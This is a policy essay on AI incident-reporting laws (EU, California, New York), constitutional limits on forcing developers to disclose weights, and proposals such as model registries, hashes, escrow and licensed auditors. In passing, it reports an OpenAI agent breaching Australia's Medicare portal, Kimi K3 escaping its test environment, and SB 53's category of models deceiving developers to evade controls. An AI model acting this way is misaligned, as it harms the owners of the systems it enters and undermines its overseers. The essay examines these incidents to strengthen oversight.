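California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to bring it closer to the Californian law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | More than 10²⁶ operations; the heavier duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | As in California |
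| Incident report | "Without undue delay" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Secrets | Officials must keep them confidential | The developer may redact what it publishes | The developer may redact what it publishes |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
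| Enforceable | Since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

California lets developers redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and New York adopted much the same rule. Developers must keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator who works for the state or has a court order could ask for it after an accident.

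The penalties are small for companies of this size. At $500 million in revenue, the threshold for California's heavier duties, the EU's maximum penalty is about 15 times California's, and the gap widens as revenue grows. Only the state attorney general can enforce SB 53, so an injured person cannot sue under it for compensation.

SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, loss of control over a model and theft of or tampering with its weights, count only if they cause death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the statute reserves for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially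 higher catastrophic risk.

California's SB-53 covers models that a company uses only internally, which avoids part of the European dispute. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Incident reports must also state whether the incident involved internal use.

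That report contains little, however. CounselStack, a legal database, lists the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and the point about internal use. A developer does not have to identify the model's version or supply a hash of its weights, so the state could learn of an incident but be unable to tell later which file was involved. An official could ask for the hash, and adding it to the form would take almost no effort.

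Neither state gives outside auditors a right to test a model. SB 53 requires developers to describe the role of any third-party evaluators in their published reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach is a useful test of the reporting laws because it involved a real system and sensitive records but apparently did little damage.

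SB 53 was in force, and OpenAI is a Californian company well above its thresholds, but the law probably would not have required a report. Nothing suggests that the breach injured anyone, and its effects were far below the scale that the law defines as catastrophic. The exception would be if the agent had deceived OpenAI's own monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI would then have had to report this within 15 days of discovering it.

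New York's 72-hour deadline was not yet in force. Even in 2027, it would apply only if the breach met New York's definition of an incident, which is similar to California's.

The EU's rules come closer to requiring a report. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A breach with minor effects in Australia fits none of these well. Under the code of practice, OpenAI might have had to report it within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach. But it could have argued that the breach was not serious or, if true, that the agent was still in testing.

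Even a timely report might not have reached Australia. A Californian report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that officials may share it with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. A European report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU. Article 78 allows but does not require the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which it has a confidentiality agreement.

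All these deadlines start when the developer finds out, so a company that does not read its agents' logs can leave an incident unreported for months without missing one. Ordinary data breach laws don't fill the gap, because they generally require the organisation that held the data to notify, and the Medicare agency could not report a breach it did not know about. A rule requiring developers to tell the owner of any system their agents enter would have covered this case directly. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

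### What Washington might add

The US government has no binding equivalent. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the order, together with the export order against Anthropic, amounts to licensing in practice. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The framework gives access to government testers but no rights to independent auditors or injured people.

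Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three stronger proposals from members of Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would raise a prior restraint problem if weights are speech.

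The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest on auditing and liability. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, with access to records and unreleased models that outside testers rarely see. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under that rule, the Medicare agency could have sued the developer without showing that an agent is a defective product, although it would still have needed to learn of the breach. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Congress is unlikely to pass any of the three proposals before its term ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

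### Can a developer refuse because the information is secret?

An American developer that objects to handing over its weights or records would probably invoke the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without paying for it. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To register its pesticides for sale, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental studies that had cost it more than $23 million. Congress later let the agency publish much of this data and use one company's data to assess a rival's product.

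The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended mainly on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute promised confidentiality for data that a company marked as secret, so using or publishing those data despite the promise could be a taking. The Court found no taking for data submitted before 1972, because the agency had made no such promise. It also found none for data submitted after the law changed in 1978, because Monsanto knew by then that the agency might use and disclose its data and submitted them anyway in exchange for the right to sell its products.

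A government that wants test results should therefore state in advance what it will do with them. It should also be careful about promising secrecy, since breaking the promise can cost it money. Because the developer's remedy is normally compensation, a takings argument is a poor reason to withhold a file during an investigation. The Supreme Court refused to block the pesticide law because Monsanto could claim payment afterwards.

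The comparison is weakest on what the company receives in exchange. Monsanto could not sell a pesticide without registration, whereas a developer can release a model in California without permission. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can make conditional on giving up property, and it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances. Developers and the state would therefore dispute whether models are more like raisins or pesticides. The evidence about cyberattacks makes the state's comparison to pesticides more plausible for the largest models than it was a few years ago.

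A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act would fit *Monsanto* better than SB 53 does, because the developer would get a permit in return for its data. But requiring a permit would also make the law harder to defend against a free speech claim.

Publishing the secret destroys the value of the weights, but a confidential inspection does not. SB 53 mostly avoids the problem by allowing redactions and exempting incident reports from the state's public records law.

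### Can it refuse because disclosure is speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. American judges use three main tests for compelled disclosure, and the choice of test usually decides the case.

The most lenient test for disclosure rules comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to mention those costs. Under this test, the government can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and is not unduly burdensome. If the speech is commercial but the information is more contestable, judges ask whether the rule directly advances a substantial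 interest without going further than necessary. If the speech is not commercial, strict scrutiny normally applies.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content. The trial judge had applied the lenient test and refused to suspend the law. The appeals court reversed because the reports did not advertise anything and forced companies to reveal their opinions on politically contested subjects. The state had defended the law as a transparency measure, but the court asked, "transparency into what?" In February 2025 California agreed not to enforce those provisions.

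An AI developer's incident report seems fairly safe under this approach, because it states facts that aren't politically contested, such as the day an agent entered a server or the hash of the weights. A published assessment of how dangerous a model might be is more open to challenge, because it requires judgement.

A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit had considered another Californian law, which made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and give the assessments to the state on request. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, so keeping an assessment confidential between a business and the government is not enough to avoid a First Amendment problem.

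A developer could use that ruling to challenge SB 53's catastrophic risk assessments. The state would answer that the assessments concern conduct, an argument that is more convincing for attacks on a power grid than for advice on making a pathogen. But SB 53 also lets each developer write its own safety framework, so the state does not dictate the company's conclusions.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI has made both arguments against another Californian law, AB 2013, which since 1 January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary covers the sources of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no provision for redacting trade secrets.

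xAI sued in a federal court in California at the end of December 2025. It argued that its choice of datasets was a trade secret that the state would destroy by making it public, and that the law compelled speech. It also called the law too vague to follow.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the lawsuit continued. He accepted that details of training data could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had described its own only in general terms and had not shown that it used datasets its rivals lacked or cleaned them in an unusual way. He also rejected the comparison with *X Corp.* at that stage, because the law did not require xAI to give its opinion on a controversial subject and he thought consumers could use information about training data to judge a model.

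The ruling left AB 2013 in force without finally deciding either constitutional claim. xAI could return with better evidence, but it would have to identify to a judge the secrets it wants to protect, at least under seal. A developer that resisted an order to hand over its test records would have to do the same. An incident investigator's request would also be harder to resist than AB 2013, since she needs the information herself and has no reason to publish it.

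## Should weights have a legal status of their own?

Some writers think weights belong in a legal category of their own. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* argues that an AI company's most valuable asset is the one that intellectual property law addresses least. That is an owner's concern, and people harmed by a model need other things from the law. A hypothetical incident can test how far the existing categories provide them.

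### Forty missed treatments

Suppose a hospital schedules treatment with an AI agent built on developer D's large language model. On 1 March 2027 new weights go into use, and the agent starts counting patients who ignore a reminder as having cancelled. By 20 March, 40 patients have missed treatment and several are seriously ill as a result.

In version A, D hosts the model and made the update itself. The hospital's software requests the model by a general name, like "gpt-4o". *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes this as a programming fault, because a dated name like "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" would have kept the version fixed. The hospital changed nothing, so it can't find the cause in its own records.

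In version B, D published its weights long ago and has never heard of the hospital. The hospital's supplier downloaded the weights, fine-tuned them and installed the result on the hospital's computers on 1 March.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a similar invented incident at a financial firm. The model's provider traces the fault to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm, which has only logs and prompts, reaches a medium-confidence finding. The regulator reaches a low-confidence one because the provider has since updated the model. The party first harmed by an incident often lacks access to the evidence that best explains it.

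Patients could sue for negligence whatever the law calls weights, so the table below shows only what each status adds. For each status, it applies the most helpful law. The copyright, product and regulated-model rows use EU law, the speech and trade secret rows use American law, and the export row uses the rescinded US rule of January 2025. The table assumes D's model is above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

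| Status | Access | Identification | Reporting | Responsibility | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work of authorship | A: no. B: partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Speech | A: no. B: partly | No | No | No | No |
| Trade secret | Partly | No | No | No | A: yes. B: partly |
| Product | Partly | Partly | No | A: yes. B: partly | Yes |
| Controlled export | No | No | No | No | A: yes. B: no |
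| Regulated model | Partly | Partly | A: yes. B: partly | Partly | Yes |

Access is the most disputed column:

- **Work of authorship.** European law lets anyone entitled to use a copy of a program study and test it, which would help the hospital in version B if weights count as a program.
- **Speech.** Free speech would protect D's right to publish the original weights, which the patients' expert could then download, but it would not get her the supplier's version.
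- **Trade secret.** A judge can order an inspection on confidential terms, but only after somebody sues.
- **Product.** A court can order disclosure once a patient has a plausible claim, though the directive does not mention running tests on a model.
- **Regulated model.** The European Commission can examine D's weights, but the patients and the hospital cannot.

The product row is marked "partly" for identification because a developer that cannot produce the weights of 1 March risks a presumption that they were defective. This gives the developer a reason to keep the weights but does not require it to. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, which may or may not include the scheduling agent. Even if it does, the logs would record what the agent did, not which weights it ran on.

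The AI Act would require D to report serious harm to health. If D learns of the harm on 20 March, the EU's code of practice gives D until 4 April to report it, or less time if a patient has died. In version B, D might never find out, and the hospital and its supplier would have to report only if the agent is high-risk. California would probably receive no report in either version, because the harm is too small to count as catastrophic under state law.

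Responsibility is clear in version A under product law, because D made the defective update. It is less clear in version B, where the supplier is responsible for the finished agent but D can argue that its weights were sound. The regulated-model row is marked "partly" because the Commission can fine D, but the fine does not go to the patients.

Confidentiality is disputed in three rows. Copyright stops people copying weights but does not keep them secret. Trade secrecy no longer protects D's published weights in version B, although it can protect the supplier's changes. The export rule did not cover published weights.

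### What no status provides

No row has a plain "yes" under identification, because none of the six statuses obliges anyone to keep old versions. In American litigation, the duty to preserve evidence usually starts when a company expects a lawsuit, and nobody would have expected one on 1 March. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) rechecked eight model variants it had tested and found that the provider had withdrawn four a month after the measurements. One of the four was a version of Gemma 3, whose weights Google publishes, so a researcher could still run it elsewhere, but not on the service the study had measured.

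Publication preserves D's original in version B, but not the supplier's fine-tuned copy, which the supplier may overwrite with the next one.

Version B can also leave the patients with nobody to sue. If the supplier goes bankrupt, they must turn to D, which will say that its model never treated silence as a cancellation. The supplier might also have started from a copy already modified by an anonymous user who may be impossible to find. *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post, attributes this difficulty to the way publishing weights splits control among the developer, the repository that hosts the files and the company that builds the product. Each of them could have prevented a different part of the harm.

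### The chip law of 1984

Congress once created a new legal status for the patterns used to make computer chips, which fit neither copyright nor patent law. Manufacturers make a chip by projecting light through a series of stencils called masks, each carrying the pattern for one layer. The patterns are expensive to design, but a competitor can copy them by buying the chip and stripping it layer by layer.

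According to Goldberg, in *Semiconductor Chip Protection as a Case Study*, the first bills tried to extend copyright to semiconductor masks, but they fitted badly with the rest of copyright law, which gives little protection to the design of useful objects. Congress instead passed the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, which covers "mask works" separately from copyright. Like masks, weights are functional, costly to produce and cheap to copy.

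The U.S. Copyright Office's *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products* describes a ten-year right to control the copying, importing and distribution of a chip design. The owner must register the design within two years of first selling the chip or lose protection, and cannot sue before registering. Anybody may copy the design "solely for the purpose of teaching, analyzing, or evaluating" it, and may use what they learn in an original design of their own. An equivalent right for weights would help auditors, but only if they could obtain the weights.

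Deposit rules for chip designs are much stricter than those for software. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Federal Statutory Protection for Mask Works*, the owner of a chip already on sale must submit four actual chips and images of every layer, magnified at least 20 times. An owner who claims trade secrets may submit partial material instead for up to two layers in every five.

This arrangement would need changes for AI. A language model with two of every five layers missing would not run, so a partial deposit would be useless to an investigator. The two-year grace period is also too long. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT 21 months later, so under the chip rule the company could have retired the model there before registering it.

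Few chipmakers have used the law. JD Supra's *The War That Never Happened* cites a study that counted a little over 1,000 registrations between 2008 and 2012. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report 2025* reports seven in the 2025 fiscal year, out of 415,780 registrations of all kinds.

Goldberg, writing in the early 1990s, blamed the statute's drafting. The statute covers circuits on "semiconductor" material, which left out flat-panel displays and disk-drive heads made in much the same way, and perhaps some new kinds of transistor. Its exception for analysis was so wide that companies thought lawsuits were hardly worth bringing, since a specialist firm could take a chip apart for $10,000 to $30,000 and supply the paperwork for a defence.

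He also blamed weak protection abroad, but registrations are still rare even though the United States extended eligibility to all members of the World Trade Organization in 1996. Chips may have become too hard to copy for the right to be worth much.

Chipmakers registered their designs to gain a property right, and stopped when they no longer valued it. AI developers would have even less reason to register weights. Those that host their models already have trade secrecy, and those that publish weights under permissive licences have chosen to let others copy them, so a registry meant to help accident investigators would have to be compulsory.

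### Registers, hashes and escrow

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose compulsory national registers for the most capable models. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to register its size, training computation, data, architecture, test results and security measures, and then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Governments would fine developers a percentage of their turnover for failing to register, and business customers would have to check that the models they used were on the register.

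The proposal does not include a licence, because McKernon and colleagues thought safety standards were too immature to enforce. They compared the proposal to company registration, which provides a name and an address to anyone who wants to sue.

That would help with responsibility, but it would do less to identify the weights of 1 March. The summary of the proposal does not list a hash among the contents, and the proposal lets developers group models into families and keep full entries only for the most capable. A routine update might never get an entry, or get one months after the patients missed their treatment.

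Adding hashes would be easy. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a system for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a secret model. The provider publishes a hash of the base model before signing any contract, so it cannot quietly substitute different weights for one customer. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the safety tests inside protected hardware, so that the hospital could later check that it was still using the model the auditors had tested.

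Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this missing link "model version attestation". Until the hardware is ready for the largest models, a developer could publish a plain hash with every update. The hospital would then have known on 1 March that the weights had changed.

A hash does not help if D has deleted the file. Under escrow, a neutral custodian holds a sealed copy and releases it only on agreed conditions. Business customers sometimes insist on escrow for source code in case their supplier goes bankrupt. The idea is less developed for weights. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's version, the provider itself copies and signs the weights after an incident, which depends on the provider acting quickly and honestly.

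Storage is not a serious obstacle for a company that can train a model with a trillion weights. At 16 bits per weight, each version takes up two terabytes, so weekly releases would add about 100 terabytes a year.

### Who would answer for modified weights

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a template bill for American state legislatures. It would classify the most capable AI models as products, even when a company provides them as a service, and treat their outputs as part of the product. That would settle the question the Florida court left open in *Garcia*.

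In version B, the bill would make D a manufacturer because it released the weights that made the harmful deployment possible. D could avoid liability only by proving that the supplier's changes were unforeseeable and caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count, and neither would any change D should have known its release would enable. The supplier could also be liable, and the patients could collect the full amount from either.

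The bill also requires developers to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years, and lets a court draw adverse conclusions if they are missing. It does not require developers to keep the weights. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) also applies to the developer of any model from which the harmful one was distilled.

### Licensing auditors

If there were enough auditors, they could examine D before anyone is hurt. Brundage and colleagues want a tiered accreditation scheme and, above it, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic supports a federal law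 requiring developers to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to review their test results.

States have already started to regulate AI auditing. In September 2026 California's governor signed laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a public register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state is supposed to certify the first verifiers by 2028. Illinois already requires audits, but Bramwell (2026) complains in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the statute describes does not exist.

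Other proposals would license the models themselves. Mark and Scher describe three American precedents: certification of aircraft designs, staged testing of drugs, and separate permits for building and operating a nuclear reactor. A licence could require a developer to deposit its weights, but it would also face the free speech objections to any ban on publishing without permission.

### Objections and replies

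*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* favours open-weight models for research because each download is a fixed version. The Future of Life Institute's bill would discourage companies from publishing weights by making them liable for almost anything a stranger did by fine-tuning them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that open models misbehave in the same ways as closed ones. Its example is Kimi K3, the Chinese company Moonshot's open-weight model, which escaped its test environment. This is a good argument for testing both kinds of model before release, but a weaker one for holding the publisher liable for every later modification.

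Registration would burden researchers much less. Chae and colleagues found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face already had a model card, so a repository could add a hash and a contact address to a page that developers already fill in. An anonymous uploader could still give a false address.

McKernon and colleagues wanted to set the threshold just above the models of 2024, but the strongest systems have long since passed it. Any legal definition of a "model" might also become outdated, as the chip law's definition of "semiconductor" did. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large developers instead of individual models, which would also cover risks unrelated to a model's size, such as sabotage by employees. The proposal would cover D in both versions of the incident, but probably not the supplier, which is likely to be a small company. A legislature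 could combine the two approaches by imposing broad safety duties on large developers and requiring anyone who sells a system that makes decisions about patients to keep versions of it.

A government store of every developer's weights would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. McKernon and colleagues accept that even a register of training methods could help a thief, and recommend collecting as little as possible. The state could instead hold only the hashes and require developers to keep the files, and the law could presume a defect if a developer cannot produce matching files. This would be safer than escrow, but it would fail if the developer went bankrupt, so escrow makes most sense for small suppliers whose models spies are less likely to target.

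Auditors may depend on the companies they audit, which could let large firms capture them. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the company under investigation, paid for the $400,000 worth of AI tokens that METR, a non-profit evaluator, used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

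A plan by the policy writer Dean Ball illustrates the danger. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, the government would license private auditors, and developers that passed their audits would gain protection from some lawsuits. Ball would not protect a developer whose model escaped from testing and defrauded strangers, but D's certificate might block the 40 patients' claim. Brundage and colleagues suggest partial remedies, including compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and a waiting period before auditors take jobs with developers. None of these removes the basic problem that the developer pays the auditor, which is the best argument for the Federation of American Scientists' idea of central funding.

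Courts can adapt existing law to new technology. In *Be It Enacted*, Ball argues that existing liability law already provides accountability and will probably work well for the next few years. The history of software supports this view. Goldberg noted that after Congress confirmed in 1980 that copyright covered programs, it had to amend the law on software only once in the following decade, to add a rental right, while judges resolved the other questions. By contrast, the law Congress wrote specifically for chips soon became outdated.

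Judges could probably decide who pays for the missed treatments, and may do it better than a statute written before anyone knew how hospitals would use such agents. But they cannot order D to keep a file before anyone has sued. Germer (2026) makes a similar point about federal oversight in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that it begins too late without records made at the time. Ball himself would not leave everything to the courts, since he wants a statute requiring the biggest developers to disclose how they test for danger.
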